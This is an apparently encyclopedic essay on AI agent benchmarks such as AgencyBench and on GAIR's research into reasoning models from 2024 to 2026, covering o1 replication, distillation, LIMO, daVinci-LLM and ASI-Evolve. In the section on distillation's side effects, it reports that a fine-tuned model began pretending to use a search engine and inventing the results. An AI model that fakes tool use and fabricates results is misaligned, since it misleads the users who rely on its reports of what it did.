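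Each task comes with a list of criteria, and the score is the percentage that the agent meets. If the score is below 60%, a second language model acts as the user, tells the agent which criteria it missed and why, and lets it try again. Programs grade whatever has a definite answer, and language models grade the rest. One model reads the code and, for games and web pages, another looks at screenshots and recordings.

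| Model | Average score | Code | Research | Passed with up to one round of feedback | With up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 24.0% | 68.8% | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.6 (open weights) | 38.6% | 11.9% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open weights) | 28.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

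In the main test, the five proprietary models averaged 48.4% and the four open-weight models averaged 32.1%. Most of GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 comes from code. GPT-5.2 also made the best use of feedback, going from 9 to 17 passes out of 32 with the second round, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 3. The models used between 1.2 and 4.1 million tokens per scenario.

The grading could be biased, because a Claude model read the code and simulated the user, a Gemini model judged the images, and either might favour models from its own family. Gemini 3 Pro did come first in games and web pages, the two categories with a visual judge. But GPT-5.2 came first overall, although no OpenAI model was a judge, and on 50 tasks the models' grades agreed very closely with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

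A larger problem is the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. Li and colleagues reran ten scenarios with different scaffolds. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 57.4% to 50.8% in their own scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 led by 71.3% to 53.5% in Anthropic's. The main ranking therefore shows only how the models compare in one particular scaffold. Li and colleagues also report it without the confidence intervals that ExplainaBoard was meant to make routine.

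### Do the limits of evaluation limit intelligence?

The article's title is wrong if taken literally. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer, and the test marked it as a failure. The test's limits lowered the score without changing what the model could do. The 20-point jump with a new scaffold is similar, since the ability was there before Li and colleagues found a set-up that brought it out.

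A weaker but more convincing claim is that developers can deliberately improve only what they can measure. If a grader marks clever solutions as failures and developers train on its grades, the model will learn to avoid such solutions. A good test can also show that a training method works. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that a model trained on long chains of related code changes scored 15.9% on AgencyBench's code tasks, compared with 11.9% for the best of the four open-weights models from the original test. The benchmark was useful for measuring this progress, which came from the training data.

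The first half of the title, that evaluation never ends, has better support. Anthropic notes that language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. Tests also need to change as people start to depend on agents. AgencyBench gives an agent credit for passing after feedback, but a customer may need the agent to succeed every time. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

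There seem to be no public AgencyBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest comparison is *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test released in July of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Agents used an average of 9.8 million tokens per task, well above the range for a whole AgencyBench scenario. The October version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), has 77 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models, solved 37 of them (48.1%). This lower percentage doesn't indicate a decline from GPT-5.2's 56.5% on AgencyBench, because that score is an average of partial marks, while the newer test counts a task as solved only if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit. Only 16.8% of all runs reached that threshold, though many of the others were still making progress late in the run.

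## Reasoning research and the case for open science, 2024 to 2026

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company published eight examples of these chains, hid the rest from users and kept its training method secret. Liu's group began trying to reproduce o1 almost immediately and reported its progress in October.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to describe their work while it was still going on, including failed attempts, rather than to match o1. They wanted other groups to waste less effort on the same mistakes. They also hoped such records would one day help train AI systems to do science, because ordinary papers leave out the failed attempts. Liu is the corresponding author of this paper and of the four later ones that continued the work to 2026.

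### Journey learning

The longest of OpenAI's eight examples, for a maths problem, is 18,751 tokens long, while the one for an English comprehension question is 757. In the examples for harder problems, words like "wait" and "alternatively" mark a doubt about a step or a change of approach. Qin and colleagues guessed that o1 had learned from long thoughts, which are written chains of reasoning that include doubts, errors and corrections before the answer. Most training data for mathematics shows only the correct steps. The researchers called training on that kind of data "shortcut learning" and training on long thoughts "journey learning".

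They tried several ways of producing long thoughts, including a debate between two models. The one they tested most fully starts with a search:

1. A small maths model proposes several first steps for a problem, then several next steps after each of those, and so on. The result is a tree of partial solutions.
2. o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, marks each step right or wrong, and the search continues only from a few of the correct ones. With three options per step and ten levels, the last level alone would otherwise need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 steps. Continuing from three steps per level cuts the whole tree to about 90.
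3. A program follows the tree towards a correct answer, with occasional detours down a wrong branch. It records why each detour failed and then returns to the correct path.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the record so that it reads smoothly, because models trained on the raw version did poorly.

Qin and colleagues made 327 long thoughts this way. They had already fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model on different datasets, and they trained each version on the long thoughts. For comparison, they trained each version on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. They tested the models on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

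| Second stage of training | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| Direct solutions | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| Long thoughts | 47.0% | 42.8% |

Long thoughts beat direct solutions by 8.4 and 8.0 points, or about 40 problems each time, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. It's less clear that the errors and corrections caused it, because the long thoughts also contained more text, and GPT-4o had polished them but apparently not the direct solutions. A better control would have been direct solutions that GPT-4o had expanded to the same length.

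The trained model's work could contain errors even when the final answer was right. In one algebra problem, it made a mistake, got a = −3.5 and checked this value against the remaining equations. It accepted −16 = −17 as correct but rejected 6 = 7, then went back and found the right value, −3.

Qin and colleagues admitted that they lacked the evidence to say how o1's long thoughts worked. In their abstract, though, they called journey learning the most crucial part of o1 that they had "successfully decoded". *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) later reported that models get stuck in redundant exploration when trained on long thoughts that branch often but don't follow any branch far, so detours are probably useful for training only if they go deep enough.

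### The distillation shortcut

In Part 2 of *O1 Replication Journey*, released in November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues dropped the tree search and got their long thoughts from o1 itself. This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), o1-mini showed users only a summary of its reasoning, so the team prompted it to expand the summary. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a maths model from Alibaba, on tens of thousands of these chains.

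| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Distilled model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

On AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school pupils, the distilled model beat o1-preview by one problem. A second run could easily reverse that lead, though the paper's subtitle says the model surpassed o1-preview. The model also stayed well behind its teacher, o1-mini.

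The result matters more as a warning about other labs' results, because if a standard recipe gets a model to o1-preview's level, reaching that level is no evidence that a lab has worked out how OpenAI did it. Huang and colleagues believed that many labs were distilling without admitting it, though they named none. Distillation became a dispute between governments in September 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

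Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a second, general-purpose model on 10,750 examples in English and Chinese to see how long chains of reasoning about mathematics would affect its other behaviour.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a false suggestion in the question (sycophancy) | 89.7% | 92.65% |
| Safety: Flames | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Safety: WildSafety | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1% | 62.7% |
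| Quality of answers to open-ended requests (LIMA) | 77.2% | 87.2% |

The gain on sycophancy makes sense, since a model that rereads its reasoning has more chances to correct a false premise. When a question assumed that the Pearl River was China's second-longest river, the model corrected this to the Yellow River. In an example from Flames, a user asked about locking an electric bicycle that was charging in a corridor. The original model gave advice on locks, while the fine-tuned one began with the risk of fire.

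On WildSafety, by contrast, the model gave 11 fewer safe answers out of 200. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the lack of safety examples in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it by adding some. They said little about the factual questions, where they reported no significant improvement, but the score on the general Chinese questions fell by more than the WildSafety score did. The model had started pretending to use a search engine and inventing the results, even though the group had recently trained models to admit ignorance.

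### Rating openness

Huang and colleagues proposed a Technical Transparency Index to show which labs were open about their methods. It gives each attempt to reproduce o1 a score out of 100, based on yes-or-no questions about data (14 points), method (33), evaluation (24) and the release of code, data and weights (29). A team that didn't use a technique still gets the points for it by saying so.

| Project | Score |
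|---|---|
| O1 Replication Journey, Part 2 | 79 |
| O1 Replication Journey, Part 1 | 76 |
| Open O1 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite | 20 |
| k0math | 16 |
| LLaMA-O1 | 11 |
| Skywork O1 | 0 |

The questions are sensible, and outsiders can check many of the answers. But the group wrote the questions, set the weights and scored its own work, which ranked first and second. In the text, Part 2 has a "perfect transparency score", but in the table it has 79. It received full marks only for method and evaluation, and 12 out of 29 for what the group released.

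Even the full marks for method are hard to defend. One of the index's questions on method is whether a paper explains the "complete workflow" for generating its long thoughts. A footnote on the first page says that under OpenAI's terms of use the distillation was for research only, and that the team would not fully disclose it. Part 2 mentions that getting the long thoughts out of o1 takes careful prompting but doesn't give the prompts, so another lab could not repeat the experiment from the paper.

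The footnote weakens the case for openness but does not refute it. The team disclosed that a score came from distillation, which is what readers most need to know. But it also asked other labs for work that outsiders can reproduce. It did not provide this itself because of a legal constraint, and companies that keep their methods secret can usually cite a constraint too.

### The "bitter lesson"

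The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. Huang and colleagues used it differently, to mean that distillation works so well that it tempts researchers away from harder problems, such as building a model that can search for solutions on its own.

A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher, so their argument that it never can is too strong. If a teacher solves a problem in two of 32 attempts, researchers can discard the 30 failures and train the student on the two successes. The student then learns from better work than the teacher usually produces.

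Huang and colleagues worried most about students, arguing that those who spend their time on prompts and quick gains learn "what works" and never "how it works". They wanted labs to keep investing in basic research and computing, and universities to give students projects that require real understanding. The paper ends by calling it "our ultimate mission" to cultivate people who think from first principles. Teachers will recognise the concern, but the paper presented no evidence about students, and distillation was too new as a route to reasoning models for much evidence to exist.

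### LIMO and the 800 examples

GAIR itself continued to use distillation. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it to argue that a model needs very few examples to learn to reason. The name stands for "less is more for reasoning", after LIMA, a 2023 paper Liu co-wrote that made a similar claim about teaching models to follow instructions. Under the LIMO hypothesis, the model must already have the relevant knowledge from pre-training, and the examples must show it how to use that knowledge over a long chain of reasoning.

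Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of maths problems and dropped those that a small model could solve within four attempts. A stronger model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept the 2,125 that it solved one to three times. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, wrote solutions. The team scored these by length (30%) and by how often they used checking words such as "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%) and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They selected the highest-scoring solution to each problem, then kept the top 800 of those. The first version, released in February 2025, had 817 examples, according to the release page, GAIR's *LIMO* (2025).

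They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, another Alibaba model, on the 800 examples and compared the result with the same model trained on two much larger datasets.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

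The abstract compares LIMO with NuminaMath. This comparison favors LIMO because NuminaMath has conventional worked solutions, and training on them made the model worse. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because its solutions also come from DeepSeek R1. LIMO still scores 13 points higher on AIME with less than a hundredth of the examples.

The model scored 57.5% on AIME with 400 examples and 69.6% with 2,000, so adding examples from the same pool kept helping, and "less is more" isn't literally true. Ye and colleagues showed that the first few hundred good examples produce most of the improvement.

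A commenter in the Hacker News thread *LIMO* (2025) objected that Qwen2.5 had already trained on millions of selected maths examples, so the 800 examples were only the last step in its training. The commenter added that picking those 800 out of a huge pool had required powerful models.

Ye and colleagues more or less agree with the first point. Their hypothesis requires a model that already has the knowledge, and one of their experiments shows how much this matters. They used the same examples to fine-tune Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size and design but with weaker pre-training in maths and code, and it scored 9.2% on AIME. The objection undercuts the abstract's claim that sophisticated reasoning "can emerge with only a few examples", because the examples brought out an ability that Alibaba had already built through pre-training, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

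Qwen2.5's ability seems to be real, not just the result of memorising answers. The AIME 2024 problems could have been in its training data, because the contest took place before Alibaba released the model. AIME 2025 was too recent to have been included, and GAIR's release page lists a score of 44.6 on it for the first version of LIMO.

GAIR's follow-up, *LIMR* (2025), partly addresses the reliance on powerful models. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. They started directly from base models, trained on 1,389 chosen questions without distilled solutions, and reported matching or beating the results from six times as much data.

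Other researchers have broadly confirmed that small datasets work, but doubt that careful selection is the reason. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough. It also reports that reasoning chains can be too long as well as too short, which counts against a formula that rewards length. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found only small differences between similar and dissimilar training sets, and warned that careful curation may not be a complete solution. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) examines how the benefits depend on training length, the data and the original model's ability, which fits LIMO's first condition.

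### daVinci-LLM and what open weights leave out

The argument over LIMO is about what Qwen2.5 learned in pre-training, and outsiders can't settle it. Alibaba released the model's weights, so anyone can run it or fine-tune it, but not the full data behind it. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, made this complaint about open-weight models in general. Developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the finished parameters and keep back what went into the training data, in what proportions, and what they tried that failed. Other researchers get a product they can use but can't tell why it turned out as it did. (Yiwei Qin also led Part 1. The Liu in second place is Yixiu Liu.)

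Qin and colleagues blamed the way the field is organised, arguing that companies have the computing power for pre-training but commercial reasons for secrecy, while universities are free to publish but have too little computing power. They presented their own team, which includes researchers from SII, as one of the few with both the computing power and the freedom to publish.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. In March 2026 they announced the release of the weights, copies of the model saved every 5,000 steps, the training logs, the code and the data they had processed themselves. They also reported more than 200 ablations (experiments that change one ingredient to see what it contributes), including those that failed. In their own tests, the model's overall score was comparable to that of OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model more than twice its size.

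The team processed the data according to a ten-level scale it calls Data Darwinism. At the low levels, programs collect text, convert it to a common format and filter out rubbish. At level 4 a language model cleans up a document without adding anything, and at level 5 it spells out reasoning that the author left implicit. Levels 6 to 9 cover increasingly ambitious synthetic data, up to whole simulated worlds, and are mostly aspirational. Qin and colleagues concluded from their ablations that deeper processing produces better models. Liu had pursued a similar idea with restructured pre-training in 2022, but without publishing a comparable series of experiments.

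Their comparison of five models on twelve kinds of disclosure implies that daVinci-LLM is the most transparent. It is plainly more transparent than Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Its lead over OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is narrower. Qin and colleagues credited OLMo 3 with publishing ablations, but gave it only partial credit, or none, for explaining its decisions and reporting negative results. That difference matters because a report of a failed experiment can save another lab weeks. But the team has again assessed its own work, and the comparison omits other fully open projects, such as Stanford's Marin, which runs its experiments in public and documents the failures.

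This data also cannot be fully transparent. Half of the last 2 trillion training tokens were question-and-answer pairs whose answers language models had generated or rewritten, and Alibaba's Qwen3 cleaned or expanded much of the scientific text. Anyone can read the resulting text, but no one outside Alibaba can fully trace what shaped Qwen3. Part 2 had warned against depending on other people's models, but by 2026 even GAIR's most open project depended on them.

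### ASI-Evolve and the training of researchers

In the same month, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, described a system that carries out AI research in a loop. At each round $t$, a language model writes a new program:

$$p_t \sim P(p \mid S_t, R_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is a sample of earlier attempts and $R_t$ is a set of relevant notes from human research. Another part of the system runs the program and scores it. A third analyzes the logs and writes a short report that later rounds can use.

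Xu and colleagues tested the system on three parts of AI development. The first was attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others. The computation it requires normally grows with the square of the text's length, and researchers have long looked for more efficient versions. Over 1,773 rounds, the system produced 1,350 designs, of which 105 beat DeltaNet, a strong human design. The best was 0.97 points ahead, nearly three times the gain from a recent human improvement. The second was pre-training data, where the system's cleaning methods raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points. The third was reinforcement learning, where its algorithms beat a standard one by up to 12.5 points on AMC32, a set of contest problems.

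These are real advances, but the headline figures favour the system. The top scorer among 1,350 candidates was probably lucky as well as good, so its lead should shrink on fresh tests. If AMC32 has 32 problems, as the name suggests, 12.5 points is four problems. The data result is the most impressive because it is an average over many benchmarks.

Liu's group had wanted to automate science from the start, and Part 1 already described its records as training material for future AI scientists. That aim is hard to reconcile with Part 2, in which Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers come to understand models by designing algorithms, running experiments and working out why they failed. Xu and colleagues treat much the same work as a bottleneck, because people can explore only a few ideas at once and their lessons are hard to pass on. In their conclusion, the role of scientists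 becomes defining the problems.

The two views are compatible if people can learn to define good problems without doing the experiments. Published records like daVinci-LLM's might help, since students could study hundreds of decisions and their results. Neither paper tests this, and ASI-Evolve still relied on experienced people to choose DeltaNet as the design to beat, pick the 100 papers behind the system's notes and decide how to score each attempt. So far, researchers have mostly learned to make such choices by doing the work that ASI-Evolve automates.
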